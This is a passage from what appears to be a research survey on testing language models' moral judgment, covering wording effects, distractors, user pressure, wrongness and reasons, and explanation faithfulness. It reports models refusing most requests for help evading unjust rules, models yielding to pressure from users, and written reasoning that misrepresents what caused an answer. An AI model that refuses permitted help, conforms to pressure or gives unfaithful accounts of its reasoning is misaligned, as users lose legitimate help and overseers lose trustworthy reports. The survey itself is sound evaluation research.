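| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 13.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 9.8% |

Small edits, such as a change in the weather, had little effect. The study treats the last column as the level of noise and concludes that the effect of small edits falls within it. This comparison slightly favors the models, because when there are two possible verdicts, three runs fail to agree 1.5 times as often as two runs do. GPT-4.1's 3.9% therefore corresponds to a disagreement rate of about 2.6% between two runs, so small edits probably did affect it a little.

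Retelling the posts had a much larger effect, but it isn't clear that point of view was the reason. When the researchers switched to the third person, 27.3% of verdicts changed. But 21.3% still changed when they kept the first person and only removed the forum's own language, so that the post ended with "Am I at fault?" Much of the effect may therefore come from models recognizing the forum and its habits of judgment.

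The study concludes that the way the question is asked affects verdicts most. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed about 23% of verdicts on unedited posts, as did moving the instructions from the user's message to the system message, which normally holds a developer's standing instructions. However, these figures come from a sample in which GPT-4.1's original verdicts were split evenly among the four ways of assigning blame. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts rarely changed under any edit. The sample therefore contained an unusually large share of cases whose verdicts change easily. On an ordinary sample, moving the instructions might well matter less than renarration.

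Verdicts changed most when the models received a post with no instructions. They differed from the original verdicts 55% of the time, and the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. But the prompt didn't ask for a verdict, and 21% of replies didn't contain one. Another model had to infer the verdicts from the advice, which is hard even for people. Two human annotators agreed on only 66% of a sample, or 89% when they only had to decide whether the reply blamed the narrator. The result is therefore better evidence of how models give advice than of whether they judge the same case differently.

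*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) cites *Robustness of Large Language Models in Moral Judgements* (Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg, 2025) as evidence that prompt templates and trivial formatting changes can also alter moral verdicts. Sauter and Schirmer therefore asked each of their questions in three formats, with the options in both orders, and averaged the answers. Averaging cancels out a preference for whichever option comes first, but also hides it, so anyone testing supervenience should report the results for each order separately.

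Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to remove these effects. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* repeated the tests of question format with four early reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and 19.4% of their verdicts changed.

### Irrelevant additions

Some psychological experiments suggest that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful when they can hear a lawnmower. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested for a similar effect in models. They placed 30 short stories and 30 images before moral questions. These were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, so a story might describe a picnic or a bad smell.

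The largest shift came from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, in easy cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. After an unpleasant story, the probability that it chose the moral option fell by more than 30 percentage points on average. But this model did worse after every kind of story, including the pleasant ones. Across all the models, unpleasant stories lowered that probability by at most a little over 10 points compared with neutral ones. Most of Llama's drop therefore probably came from reading several hundred characters of unrelated text before a very short question. The images had a much smaller effect, about one point.

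Two other small models also judged other people's conduct more harshly after unpleasant stories. Qwen3 4B was over 15 points more likely to call an everyday act wrong than after neutral stories. Shaw and colleagues found no reliable effect for GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, on either set of questions about other people's conduct.

These results concern relevance, since a story about a bad smell adds a fact. The models may also have misunderstood the question. For example, Qwen3 4B reasoned that an earlier experience with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and influenced the decision. That is a reasonable way to predict what someone *will* do, but not to decide what they ought to do. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and letting them reason first reduced the effect but did not remove it.

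In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) used the same 30 stories and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They wrote 1,000 vignettes and asked eight current models to list the morally relevant features of each. They asked again after adding irrelevant details, unrelated chat histories or the stories. The models often listed a different number of features, but the content of the lists stayed similar, as measured by a program that compares the meanings of texts.

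The two studies are compatible, because Kilov and colleagues did not ask for verdicts, and a model can list the same features twice but weigh them differently. Their measure may also miss small differences that matter, since "he was able to help" and "he was unable to help" are similar texts. Still, if the lists are stable, irrelevant material probably doesn't stop these models from identifying what matters in a case.

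### Pressure from the user

Users often push back on an answer. Kim and Flanigan (2026) imitated this in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* by adding a note to two-option multiple-choice questions saying that experts, or most respondents, favored one of the options. This was sometimes the benchmark's answer and sometimes the other option. The study tested nine models, from very small ones up to GPT-4o, on both factual and moral questions.

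On factual questions, the strongest notes led models to correct 40% of their wrong answers and abandon 32% of their right ones. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can distinguish good pressure from bad on factual questions but not on moral ones.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because before any pressure the models matched the benchmark on only 50.3% of the moral questions, about what guessing would achieve. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, there is no reason to expect it to keep the "right" ones more often than the "wrong" ones when a note contradicts them. Even a model that handled pressure sensibly would then change both at about the same rate.

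The study's counts imply that even when at least seven of the nine models gave the same answer to a moral question, they matched the benchmark only about 51% of the time, so they weren't simply unsure. The models may have mostly chosen by position, which would produce this result because the benchmark's answer was option A exactly half the time. Faulty labels or a faulty conversion to two options could also explain it.

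The study is better evidence of how often models change their answers. When given the strongest notes, GPT-4o changed 13% of the moral answers that had matched the benchmark, and GPT-4o mini changed 68%. Asking the models to reason for a sentence or two raised the average share changed from 37% to 51%. Telling them not to conform to outside opinion lowered it to 16%, but also made them less likely to follow notes that pointed towards the benchmark's answer.

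Pressure from users doesn't always move the verdict the way they want. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, adding a remark such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" made models 4.3 percentage points more likely to put the blame on the narrator alone. But narrators who insisted that they had done nothing wrong also received more blame, by 1.9 points. In one post, a man's girlfriend, who gets anxious after drinking caffeine, asked him for a cup of tea, and he tried to talk her out of it. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

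The new ending may reveal something about the man's attitude, which many people consider relevant to blame. A cleaner test would be to keep his account unchanged and ask only whether he should have tried to change her mind.

### Consistency within one ethical theory

Nokhiz and colleagues compared models' replies to prompts that presented the same scenario in the style of the same ethical theory. In their worst case, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. The replies contradicted each other in seven of nine pairs (78%). The study's figures add up to contradictions in 19 of 108 pairs overall, or about 18%.

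Even 18% is probably too high. One prompt says that lying to the mother violates a universal duty to tell the truth, then asks, "Is this morally correct?" Another says that telling her the truth puts a rigid rule ahead of protecting a vulnerable person, then asks the same question. "This" refers to lying in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the second, so a model could answer yes to one and no to the other without contradicting itself.

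The method for finding contradictions is also very strict. In one of Llama's replies, the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and in another it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Most readers would see two vague versions of the same view, but Nokhiz and colleagues translated both replies into logical formulas and counted the mismatch as an inconsistency.

The prompts also never named the theory, so we can't tell whether the models had adopted it. In a better test, researchers would tell the model to apply one theory, ask it about one act, and change only the wording of the question.

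### When the facts do change

A model that never changes its verdict passes every invariance test, so testers also need to check that verdicts change when a relevant fact does. Schröder and colleagues found that some older models were poor at changing their verdicts in such cases.

Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a common moral rule. In one dilemma, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. The researchers then changed each dilemma in up to three ways, by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with someone close, such as "your family". Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that started out strict about rules shifted about as much as the others.

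Only the change to "your family" clearly alters the facts. The other two mostly emphasize benefits and suffering that the original already implied, so some of the shift may be a framing effect. Sauter and Schirmer did not test irrelevant changes, such as different weather, for comparison. Their results show that models respond to these three changes, but not that they respond to them more than to irrelevant ones.

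They also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, in one of the few studies to measure people and models on the same changes. People shifted by about as much as the models did: 12 points when the victims were close to them, 11 when the description was vivid, and 8 when the benefits were explicit. Most models responded most strongly to explicit benefits. There was little sign that the dilemmas that shifted people's judgments more also shifted the models' more. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's shifts correlated with people's at between 0.09 and 0.40, depending on the type of change. With 20 dilemmas, even 0.40 could easily be due to chance.

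Other evidence suggests that wording can affect models more than people. Kim and Flanigan cite research by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), who found amplified biases in models' moral decisions, including a stronger preference for doing nothing and a tendency to flip their decision when a yes/no question was reworded. Shaw and colleagues compare their results with experiments on people, but they did not give people the same stories and questions, so their study can't show whether irrelevant material affects models more than people.

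Libert and colleagues tested both halves of the requirement on the same scenarios. As the stakes rose, most models' behavior either moved in one direction or stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the costlier plan in 96% of runs when it cost little more and in 2% when it cost half the customer's pension. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large hardly changed. GPT-5.4 became less likely to recommend the plan until the fourth level of stakes, then more likely at the fifth. A model that never changes gets a perfect score on the measure of direction, so that measure alone can't distinguish good judgment from rigidity.

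The researchers also added facts that should have settled each dilemma. In the data-policy scenario, for example, the legal team warned that the internal documents contained errors, and the customer asked to read the policy online. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had almost always answered the customer directly while the dilemma was open, sometimes still did so. It chose the right option in only about seven in ten runs across the settled versions of that scenario. GPT-5.4 always chose correctly in those versions, although its behavior had been unstable before the facts were added. A model can therefore be consistent on an open dilemma and still respond less reliably to a decisive fact than a model that wavers.

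In Walter's case, a tester could compare how much the verdict shifts when a relevant fact changes with how much it shifts when only the wording does. Suppose a model's verdict is "obligated" in 90% of runs when Walter is healthy and in 20% after the crash, while replacing "crash" with "collision" shifts the figure by 5 percentage points. The crash then affects the verdict far more than the choice of word does. If rewording shifted the figure by 60 points, the 70-point effect of the crash would be much weaker evidence that the verdict depends on the facts.

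### Older and newer models

These studies give no clear sign that newer models are steadier. Llama 3.3 is one of the oldest models that Libert and colleagues tested on their main scenarios, and its largest gap between wordings was smaller than those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But the study has only three scenarios and doesn't compare successive versions of the same model. Kim and Flanigan found that models with more factual knowledge were less swayed by misleading notes on factual questions, but not on moral ones. The problem with their moral questions makes the moral result hard to trust.

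Sauter and Schirmer compared older and newer models from the same companies and found that newer OpenAI and Anthropic models shifted less when the context changed, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more. The study had no irrelevant changes to compare against, so the smaller shifts could mean that the OpenAI and Anthropic models had become steadier or less responsive to things that matter. Most of the other results come from GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and small open models. Companies have since replaced even the newest models in Libert and colleagues' study, so anyone studying current models will have to rerun these tests.

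## Testing whether wrongness is treated as a reason

A model could give the same verdicts when questions are reworded and still use "wrong" as an empty label. A more direct test is whether the model respects the constraint that there is always some reason against a wrong act. This constraint is easily confused with two stronger claims, and the best-known experiments on people concern one of those.

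Suppose that Walter is healthy, leaves Brown stranded at the airport and goes to the cinema, and that this is wrong. Philosophers have drawn three different conclusions from judgments like that:

- The reason link: there was some reason for Walter not to go to the cinema.
- Overridingness: the reasons against going outweighed the reasons for going.
- Internalism: if Walter himself judged that going was wrong, he was at least slightly motivated not to go.

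Overridingness implies the reason link, because a reason has to exist to outweigh anything. Internalism implies neither, because it is about Walter's psychology, and he could feel reluctant without having a good reason, or vice versa.

### Why philosophers accept or deny these claims

In *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism*, Smith includes both the reason link and overridingness in the form of moral rationalism he considers most plausible. On this view, if an act is forbidden, there are moral reasons against it that outweigh all the reasons for it, moral or otherwise. But a moral reason against an act is not enough to make it forbidden. Smith imagines hurrying to catch a train to a play he has always wanted to see and passing someone who is struggling with parcels. There is a moral reason to stop and help, but if it doesn't outweigh the reason to see the play, walking on is permissible.

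Darwall (2017), in *What Are Moral Reasons?*, argues for overridingness from the nature of blame:

1. If an act is wrong, a person who does it without an excuse is blameworthy.
2. We can't coherently blame people for doing what we accept they had sufficient reason to do.
3. So nobody ever has sufficient reason to do what is wrong.

Darwall illustrates the second step with Paul Gauguin, who left his family to paint in Tahiti. We can't blame Gauguin for leaving if we accept that his art gave him sufficient reason to go, though we can still think less of him for it.

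*Consequentialism and Moral Rationalism* by Douglas Portmore also defends a version of overridingness, on which people can be morally required to do only what they have decisive reason to do. Portmore uses it to argue against utilitarianism. In a world where everyone is rich and happy, utilitarianism would require Portmore to give a travel laptop to someone who already has four computers if that person would enjoy it very slightly more. Portmore surely lacks decisive reason to do this, so if overridingness is true, utilitarianism is false.

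*Right Acts and Blameworthy Motives* (2009) discusses an apparent counterexample to the step about blame. Bob defends an innocent person from an attacker, but only because it gives him an excuse to be violent. He does what he has most reason to do, yet he seems blameworthy. Portmore's answer, which seems fair, is that Bob is to blame for his malicious desire and not for the act. A more serious problem is that some utilitarians accept the point about the laptop and keep their theory. Portmore reports that Henry Sidgwick and Peter Singer agree that utilitarianism can demand more than people have decisive reason to do, but don't count this as an objection. Both clearly have moral concepts, so agreeing with them would not show that a model has a poor grasp of "wrong".

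Philippa Foot's comparison with etiquette threatens the link between wrongness and reasons. Etiquette determines what we ought to do by its own standards, but, as Darwall explains, it doesn't follow that anyone has a genuine reason to do it. If morality is similar, an act can be wrong by moral standards even though someone who doesn't care about those standards has no reason to avoid it. Bernard Williams reached a similar conclusion from a general view of reasons, that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about.

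Smith holds that moral reasons don't depend on what anyone happens to want. Smith points out that, on this view, anyone who doubts that such reasons exist must also doubt that anything is wrong. Foot can keep morality without such reasons, but has to give up the link between wrongness and reasons. A model that gave up this link on Foot's grounds would hardly be confused about what "wrong" means.

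Internalism faces a different objection, based on the amoralist, who sincerely judges that an act is wrong and doesn't care. David Brink and other externalists think such a person is possible. Internalists reply that the amoralist isn't making a real moral judgment, or they limit their claim to people who are practically rational or psychologically normal. Psychopaths are the usual real-life candidates, and Zarpentine notes that rational amoralists would threaten moral rationalism too. Maibom (2005) answers in *Moral unreason* that psychopaths' practical reasoning is impaired, so they may not be rational amoralists. An amoralist's indifference isn't evidence against the reason link anyway, since people can ignore reasons they have.

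### What people say about judgment without motivation

Shaun Nichols (2002) asked 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal who has killed people for their money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Most of the students (85%) answered that John really understands that hurting others is wrong, which Nichols took as evidence against internalism. Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, repeated the experiment word for word with 93 online participants, and only 48% gave that answer.

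The story also leaves open whether John feels slight reluctance, which is all internalism requires. And "understands" may be the wrong word to ask about, because a person can understand that something counts as wrong without personally believing that it is wrong.

In *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, Strandberg and Björklund tried to fix both problems. They told 176 participants, mostly students, about Anna, who watches a program about a famine and is not at all motivated to give money. They then asked whether it could be the case that Anna *thinks* she is morally required to give. In the basic version, 76% said yes. The figure was 79% both when Anna was mentally healthy and when she was deeply depressed, and 60% when she was apathetic.

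These answers count against the limited forms of internalism as well as the simple one. If moral judgment had to motivate healthy people but not depressed ones, participants should have been much less willing to say that the healthy Anna makes a moral judgment. Most people said no only when Anna was a psychopath, and 42% said yes in that case. Strandberg and Björklund suspect that many people think psychopaths can't make moral judgments at all, whatever their motivation.

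Both of them also worked on the study by Björnsson and colleagues, which reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In that study, Anna is choosing between two identical phones at the same price. If she takes the left one, $20 goes to starving children. She classifies not taking it as "morally wrong" but has no desire to take it. The researchers varied the explanation for her indifference, and in one version she was instead torn between her conscience and her preference for a black phone.

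| Anna's situation | Said she "understands" it is wrong | Said she "believes" it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unmoved, with no explanation | 55% | 36% |
| Unmoved because she is a psychopath | 76% | 46% |
| Unmoved, and calls acts "wrong" only because most people do | 51% | 45% |
| Unmoved because a personal crisis has left her listless | 81% | 70% |
| Struggles, then buys the phone she prefers | 85% | 80% |

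Björnsson and colleagues conclude that most people probably have an internalist conception of moral belief. The figures for the psychopath alone don't establish this, since 46% of a sample of 79 is easily consistent with an even split in the population. The contrast between 80% and 36% is much stronger evidence that motivation affects people's answers. But an externalist can say that participants took Anna's unexplained indifference as a sign that she didn't hold the moral belief, just as we might doubt that a man dislikes rain if he never opens an umbrella.

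The Anna who follows other people's usage is the most relevant to language models, because a model that merely tracks how people use "wrong" would be like her. Although 45% of participants said that she "believes" the choice is wrong, only 20% said that she "herself thinks" so. This result shows that participants can attribute a moral belief to someone without attributing to her a judgment of her own.

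*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* proposes that the word "belief" causes the disagreement. A thin belief just represents something as true, while a thick belief also involves something like caring about it or acting on it. On this account, internalism is true of thick belief and externalism is true of thin belief. One experiment was about Michael, a sandwich-shop worker who has lost all motivation to be honest about his overtime. 17% of participants said he "believes" that he ought to tell the truth, but 76% said that "at least on some level" he "thinks" so.

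This is plausible, but the two questions differ in more than the verb. Björnsson and colleagues found almost no difference between "believes" (46%) and "herself thinks" (49%) in the story about the psychopath, so the phrase "at least on some level" may explain most of the difference in responses. People don't agree with just any claim that includes the phrase, though. In a story about a politician who had only ever served the wealthy, only 6% said that on some level he thinks he ought to help the poor.

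All of these experiments test internalism. None of them measured whether participants thought John had any reason not to kill, or whether they thought Anna had enough reason to take the other phone, so they provide no human baseline for the reason link or overridingness.

### Questions that keep the claims apart

A tester could ask a model how much sense a speaker makes when saying each of these sentences:

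| Sentence | What a high or low rating would suggest |
|---|---|
| "It's wrong, but there is no reason at all not to do it." | A high rating means the model doesn't treat the reason link as conceptual |
| "It's wrong, but she has good enough reason to do it." | A high rating fits Sidgwick's and Singer's position |
| "She thinks it's wrong, but she isn't at all reluctant to do it." | A high rating fits externalism |
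| "It's rude, but there is no reason at all not to do it." | A rating close to the one for "wrong" fits Foot's comparison |
| "There's a reason not to do it, but it isn't wrong." | A low rating means the model confuses having a reason against an act with its being wrong |

The result would count as evidence that the model does not treat wrongness as a reason only if the model rated the first sentence highly and could not explain why.

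Judgments about cases need more care, because most stories make the reason link too easy to respect. Brown is waiting at the airport, so a model can find a reason against Walter's trip to the cinema without connecting that reason to "wrong". A better story removes the obvious reasons:

> Ruth promised her dying aunt that she would never sell the aunt's piano. The aunt has since died. Nobody else knows about the promise, and nobody else would mind. Ruth sells the piano to pay for a holiday.

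In separate runs, the tester asks whether Ruth acted wrongly and whether there was any reason for her not to sell. If a model answers "wrong" in 70% of runs and "there was a reason" in 50%, at least 20% of paired answers would combine "wrong" with "no reason", by the same arithmetic as for "ought" and "can".

A second version could add that Ruth has never cared about keeping promises. If the model still calls the sale wrong but no longer finds a reason against it, its answers fit Williams's view. If neither answer changes, they fit Smith's.

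### What "reason" refers to

The word "reason" can refer to self-interest, to morality or to all considerations together. In Darwall's example, it will probably rain, and the only umbrella available is yours. My comfort is a reason for me to take it, and that taking it might be theft is a reason not to. What I ought to do prudentially, morally and all things considered are three separate questions. If a model's answer includes the claim that Ruth had "no reason not to sell", the phrase may mean only that selling was not against her interests.

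"Reason" can also mean an explanation. In "Ruth's reason for selling was the holiday," the holiday explains why she sold, whether or not it counted in favor of selling.

The tester can avoid both readings by asking, "Does anything count against selling the piano, whether or not it affects Ruth or matters to her?" If the tester asked instead whether there was a *moral* reason, a yes would reveal very little, because Foot could grant that there was one in the same sense in which etiquette supplies "reasons of etiquette". To test overridingness, the tester should ask whether Ruth had sufficient reason to sell, all things considered, including her own interests.

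The model's answer should also include the reason. "She might feel guilty" appeals to Ruth's interests, so the tester should score it separately from "she gave her word". The answer need not include the wrongness of the sale as a reason. Darwall thinks an act's wrongness is a further reason against it, beyond whatever makes it wrong, but someone can deny this and still accept the reason link, because the promise alone would be reason enough against the sale.

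### Kidneys and responsibility

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* comes closer to testing whether models' moral judgments affect their choices. In its main scenarios, two patients need the same kidney. Patient B has a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or, in some versions, poor diet, and Patient A does not. The study tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, and compared them with people from an earlier experiment.

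People and models gave nearly the same average rating, 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5, when asked whether Patient B was responsible for the harmful behavior. But when asked who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose Patient A, while models with reasoning chose Patient A 9.4% of the time and models without reasoning 24.7%. Most models chose to decide at random.

This doesn't breach the reason link. If Patient B's drinking was wrong, it follows that there was a reason for Patient B not to drink, but not that there is a reason to give someone else the kidney. People who think hospitals should ignore blame understand "wrong" as well as anyone.

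The models' choices were mostly consistent with another of their moral judgments. They rated allocation based on Patient B's behavior as unfair, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people. When models that reasoned had rated the patient highly responsible but still chose at random, their written reasoning usually acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside for fairness. The fairness question came after the choice, so the models could have been justifying what they had already chosen, but the results were much the same when the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation.

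The study argues that the pattern doesn't come only from training models to avoid controversial answers. The models call the allocation unfair, and reasoning, if anything, makes them more likely to choose at random. This is a good argument that they aren't just being evasive, but training could also have taught them the fairness norm itself. The norm would be no less a reason in their answers, since people also learn their moral views from others.

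### Refusing to help people break unjust rules

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote requests for help evading rules, such as a housing policy that discriminates by family status. In each request, the rule had an illegitimate source, indefensible content or an unfair application, or the user had a good excuse for breaking it. A smaller set of control requests involved rules that deserved compliance. Across 18 model configurations, models gave no usable help with 75.4% of the requests about defective rules, either refusing outright or offering something else.

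In 57.5% of their replies to those requests, the models discussed whether the rule deserved compliance. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models often recognize that a rule is questionable and refuse anyway. But a reply counted as discussing the issue even if it defended the rule, and human reviewers found that the model scoring the replies gave credit for discussion too readily. We therefore can't tell from this figure how often a model judged a rule unjust and then refused to help.

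Even a model that did exactly this would not necessarily breach the reason link. When it is permissible for a tenant to break an unjust rule, an adviser might still do nothing wrong by refusing to help, since the adviser may worry about legal trouble or doubt the tenant's account. To breach the link, a model would have to judge both that *refusing* is wrong and that nothing counts against refusing. Neither this study nor the one about kidneys collected that pair of judgments.

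Trained caution explains at least part of the pattern. Models helped with 24.6% of requests about defective rules and 4.2% of control requests, so the quality of the rule made some difference. This gap was 33 percentage points when helping required no independently dangerous knowledge and 9 points when it did, as we would expect if general caution about dangerous requests often outweighs a model's assessment of the rule. But models still declined 59.6% of the requests about defective rules that posed no such danger, which suggests that they are also cautious about rule-breaking itself.

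Caution varied greatly between companies' models. Grok 4 helped with 58% of requests to evade defective rules, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8%. But Grok 4's higher rate is poor evidence that it has a better grasp of "unjust", because it was also far more willing to help people evade rules that deserved compliance, helping with 33.5% of these control requests.

### Measuring whether a judgment has any pull

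People accept that someone can judge an act wrong and still do it. In the study by Björnsson and colleagues, 80% said that Anna believed her choice was wrong when she struggled and then made it anyway. By that standard, a model that sometimes does what it judges wrong is not unusual. It would be more worrying if a model's judgments made no difference to what it did.

A tester could estimate this with pairs of scenarios like the one in which Dana has to report a hospital's waiting time. The model first judges the act in the third person, then has the chance to do it:

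pull = share of runs in which it does acts it judged permissible − share in which it does acts it judged wrong

If a model does 60% of the acts it judged permissible and 20% of those it judged wrong, the pull is 40 points. An amoralist would score about zero, but so would a model that refuses everything, so the tester has to report both percentages. A positive score doesn't prove that the judgment caused the difference. A model might both condemn and refuse acts because their descriptions contain words like "falsify". The permissible and wrong versions of each scenario should therefore share as much wording as possible.

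## What a pass or a failure shows

Suppose a model keeps answering that Walter, who is in hospital, is still obligated to pick Brown up as he promised. The model may have a poor grasp of "obligated", or it may have made a performance error, like a student who knows the material but misreads the exam question. Testers should decide which errors to check for before they see the results, because someone who wants to defend a model can always find another way to explain a failure. They should apply the same checks to passes, because a model that overlooked Walter's promise would also answer "not obligated".

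### Explaining a failure away

A model might fail because it misread the story, and this explanation is the simplest to check. The tester can ask whether Walter is able to get to the airport, but if the story contains the words "physically unable to go", a model can answer correctly by copying them. A better question requires an inference, such as "Could Walter be standing in the arrivals hall when Brown lands?" A model that answers this correctly and still answers "obligated" has probably not misread the story.

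If a model breaches a constraint under only one phrasing, the wording may be responsible. Models have given opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they picked from a list or answered briefly in their own words, according to Julia Haas, Joshua May and others, quoted in a UAB Reporter (2026) article about their *Nature* paper. The tester should therefore reword the item, for instance by replacing "obligated" with "has a duty", and also ask the model to answer in its own words.

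Repeated runs show how much of a failure is noise, but they can be hard to interpret. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar asks whether a model is incompetent if its single answers vary but the majority always comes out the same way, or whether the majority is its true answer. When a person gives a wrong answer one time in twenty and corrects it when asked, we call it a slip. A tester can look for slips by showing a model its answer and asking whether it is right. Models often back down when questioned, so the tester also has to question the answers that respect the constraint. If a model withdraws 90% of the answers that breach the constraint but only 10% of the others, the breaches look like slips. If it withdraws 90% of both, its corrections aren't evidence that the breaches were slips.

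Trained caution is harder to detect. Companies train models to avoid replies that could upset or harm someone, so a model might answer "obligated" because its training discourages excusing broken promises. Lazar blames this kind of training, not a lack of ability, for models' refusals to help people evade unjust rules. When Lazar searched for forum posts by people who wanted to get around such rules, OpenAI's Codex flatly refused to help. Claude explained its reluctance and became more willing once Lazar had addressed its concerns. Asking a model to explain its answer can therefore reveal caution. The tester can also tell the model that nobody will act on its answer, as long as this doesn't hint at which answer is wanted. The tester can also use a trivial duty, such as a promise to bring the biscuits to a meeting. If the model still breaches the constraint, caution is an unlikely reason.

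If a violation of a conceptual constraint holds up under all these checks, it is evidence that the model has a poor grasp of the moral concept, unless the model can defend its answer as a competent philosopher might.

### Whether explanations can replace interviews

Thompson's interviews showed that people often meant something other than what their ratings implied. Testers can also ask models what they meant, but the reply helps only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers can't observe this reasoning directly. They have to rely on indirect measures, which can disagree.

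There are good reasons to doubt that a model's written reasoning shows what caused its answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) cites Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that such reasoning can systematically misrepresent the cause, and Chen and colleagues (2025), who found the same problem in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a study by Samway and colleagues (2025) of more than 50 models and 640 versions of the trolley problem. Reasoning that models wrote before answering appealed more to duties, while explanations they wrote afterwards appealed more to consequences. A tester who asks for reasons after the verdict may therefore get different reasons from the ones that led to it.

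Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report more encouraging results. They tested whether explanations from 18 models helped an observer predict what each model would do next. Five models acted as observers, some of them also among the 18. Each saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a similar one, both with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

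gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise observers' accuracy from 70% to 79%, they eliminate 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Actual gains ranged from 11% to 37% across models. However, explanations by a different model that had given the same answer were almost as useful. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Most of the benefit apparently came from reading any plausible rationale, and only a little from information that the model alone had.

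The gain also varied by subject. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In one dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men.

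A model's explanation of a moral verdict can't replace an interview by itself, but it gives the tester a prediction to check. Suppose a model answers that Adams is obligated to meet Brown in the version where he stays at home, and explains that he should have left by 11:30. The tester can change the story so that Adams never had the chance to get there in time. In the new version, he makes the promise at 11:15, without realizing that the restaurant is three hours away, and later decides that he doesn't feel like going. If the explanation was faithful, the model should answer "not obligated" to this version in a new conversation.

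People who read the explanations can also be biased. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people reading models' moral reasoning noticed omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented facts. Their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had spotted a mistake. A tester who is convinced of OIC may too readily accept a poor argument for "not obligated", so someone who hasn't seen the verdict should score the reasons wherever possible.

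### Passing by imitation

The facsimile problem is that a model may give the right answer by imitating what people write, without any sensitivity to what makes the answer right. According to UAB Reporter, May distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. Models' training data probably includes the standard test questions and commentary on them. Haas, May and their colleagues therefore recommend writing new questions that a model that imitates familiar answers would get wrong, and varying both morally relevant and morally irrelevant details.

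Two stories could do this for OIC:

- Walter is in hospital with two broken legs. He has promised to phone Brown at noon, and there is a working phone beside his bed.
- Walter is healthy and at home, with his car outside. He has promised to hand in a book at the library desk by noon, but the library burned down last night.

A model that only associates hospitals with excuses would get both stories wrong, since Walter can keep his promise in the first but not in the second. Right answers to many such pairs would be much harder to explain as imitation than a right answer about the airport.

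Consistent answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because training can produce them directly. *Consistency Is Not Validity* describes an experiment in which a small Gemma model argued about dilemmas from classic novels and judged which of its own arguments were better. The researchers then trained it to produce arguments more like the ones it preferred. On ambiguous dilemmas, swapping the order of the options changed 14.3% of the model's verdicts before training and 6.6% after. The trained model also hedged far less and wrote "must" and "should" much more often.

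Training made the model more consistent but did not improve its judgment. It sided with whoever was telling the story, whichever side that was, about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%). It accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. These changes are small, and the researchers trained only one small model, once per setup. Putting four worked examples in the prompt, without any training, also cut the order effect to 2.1%, but it raised acceptance of the user's framing from 5.2% to 29.0%. A model that passes an order test may therefore have learned only to commit to an answer.

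### Studies of moral competence

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, looked at more than verdicts. They gave six models 12 short stories from published research and asked them to identify the morally relevant features of each story, judge how important those features were, say what reasons the features supplied, reach an overall conclusion and name any further information that would help. About 590 people then compared pairs of responses, some of which were written by people with no training in philosophy. No model did worse than the human writers on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four.

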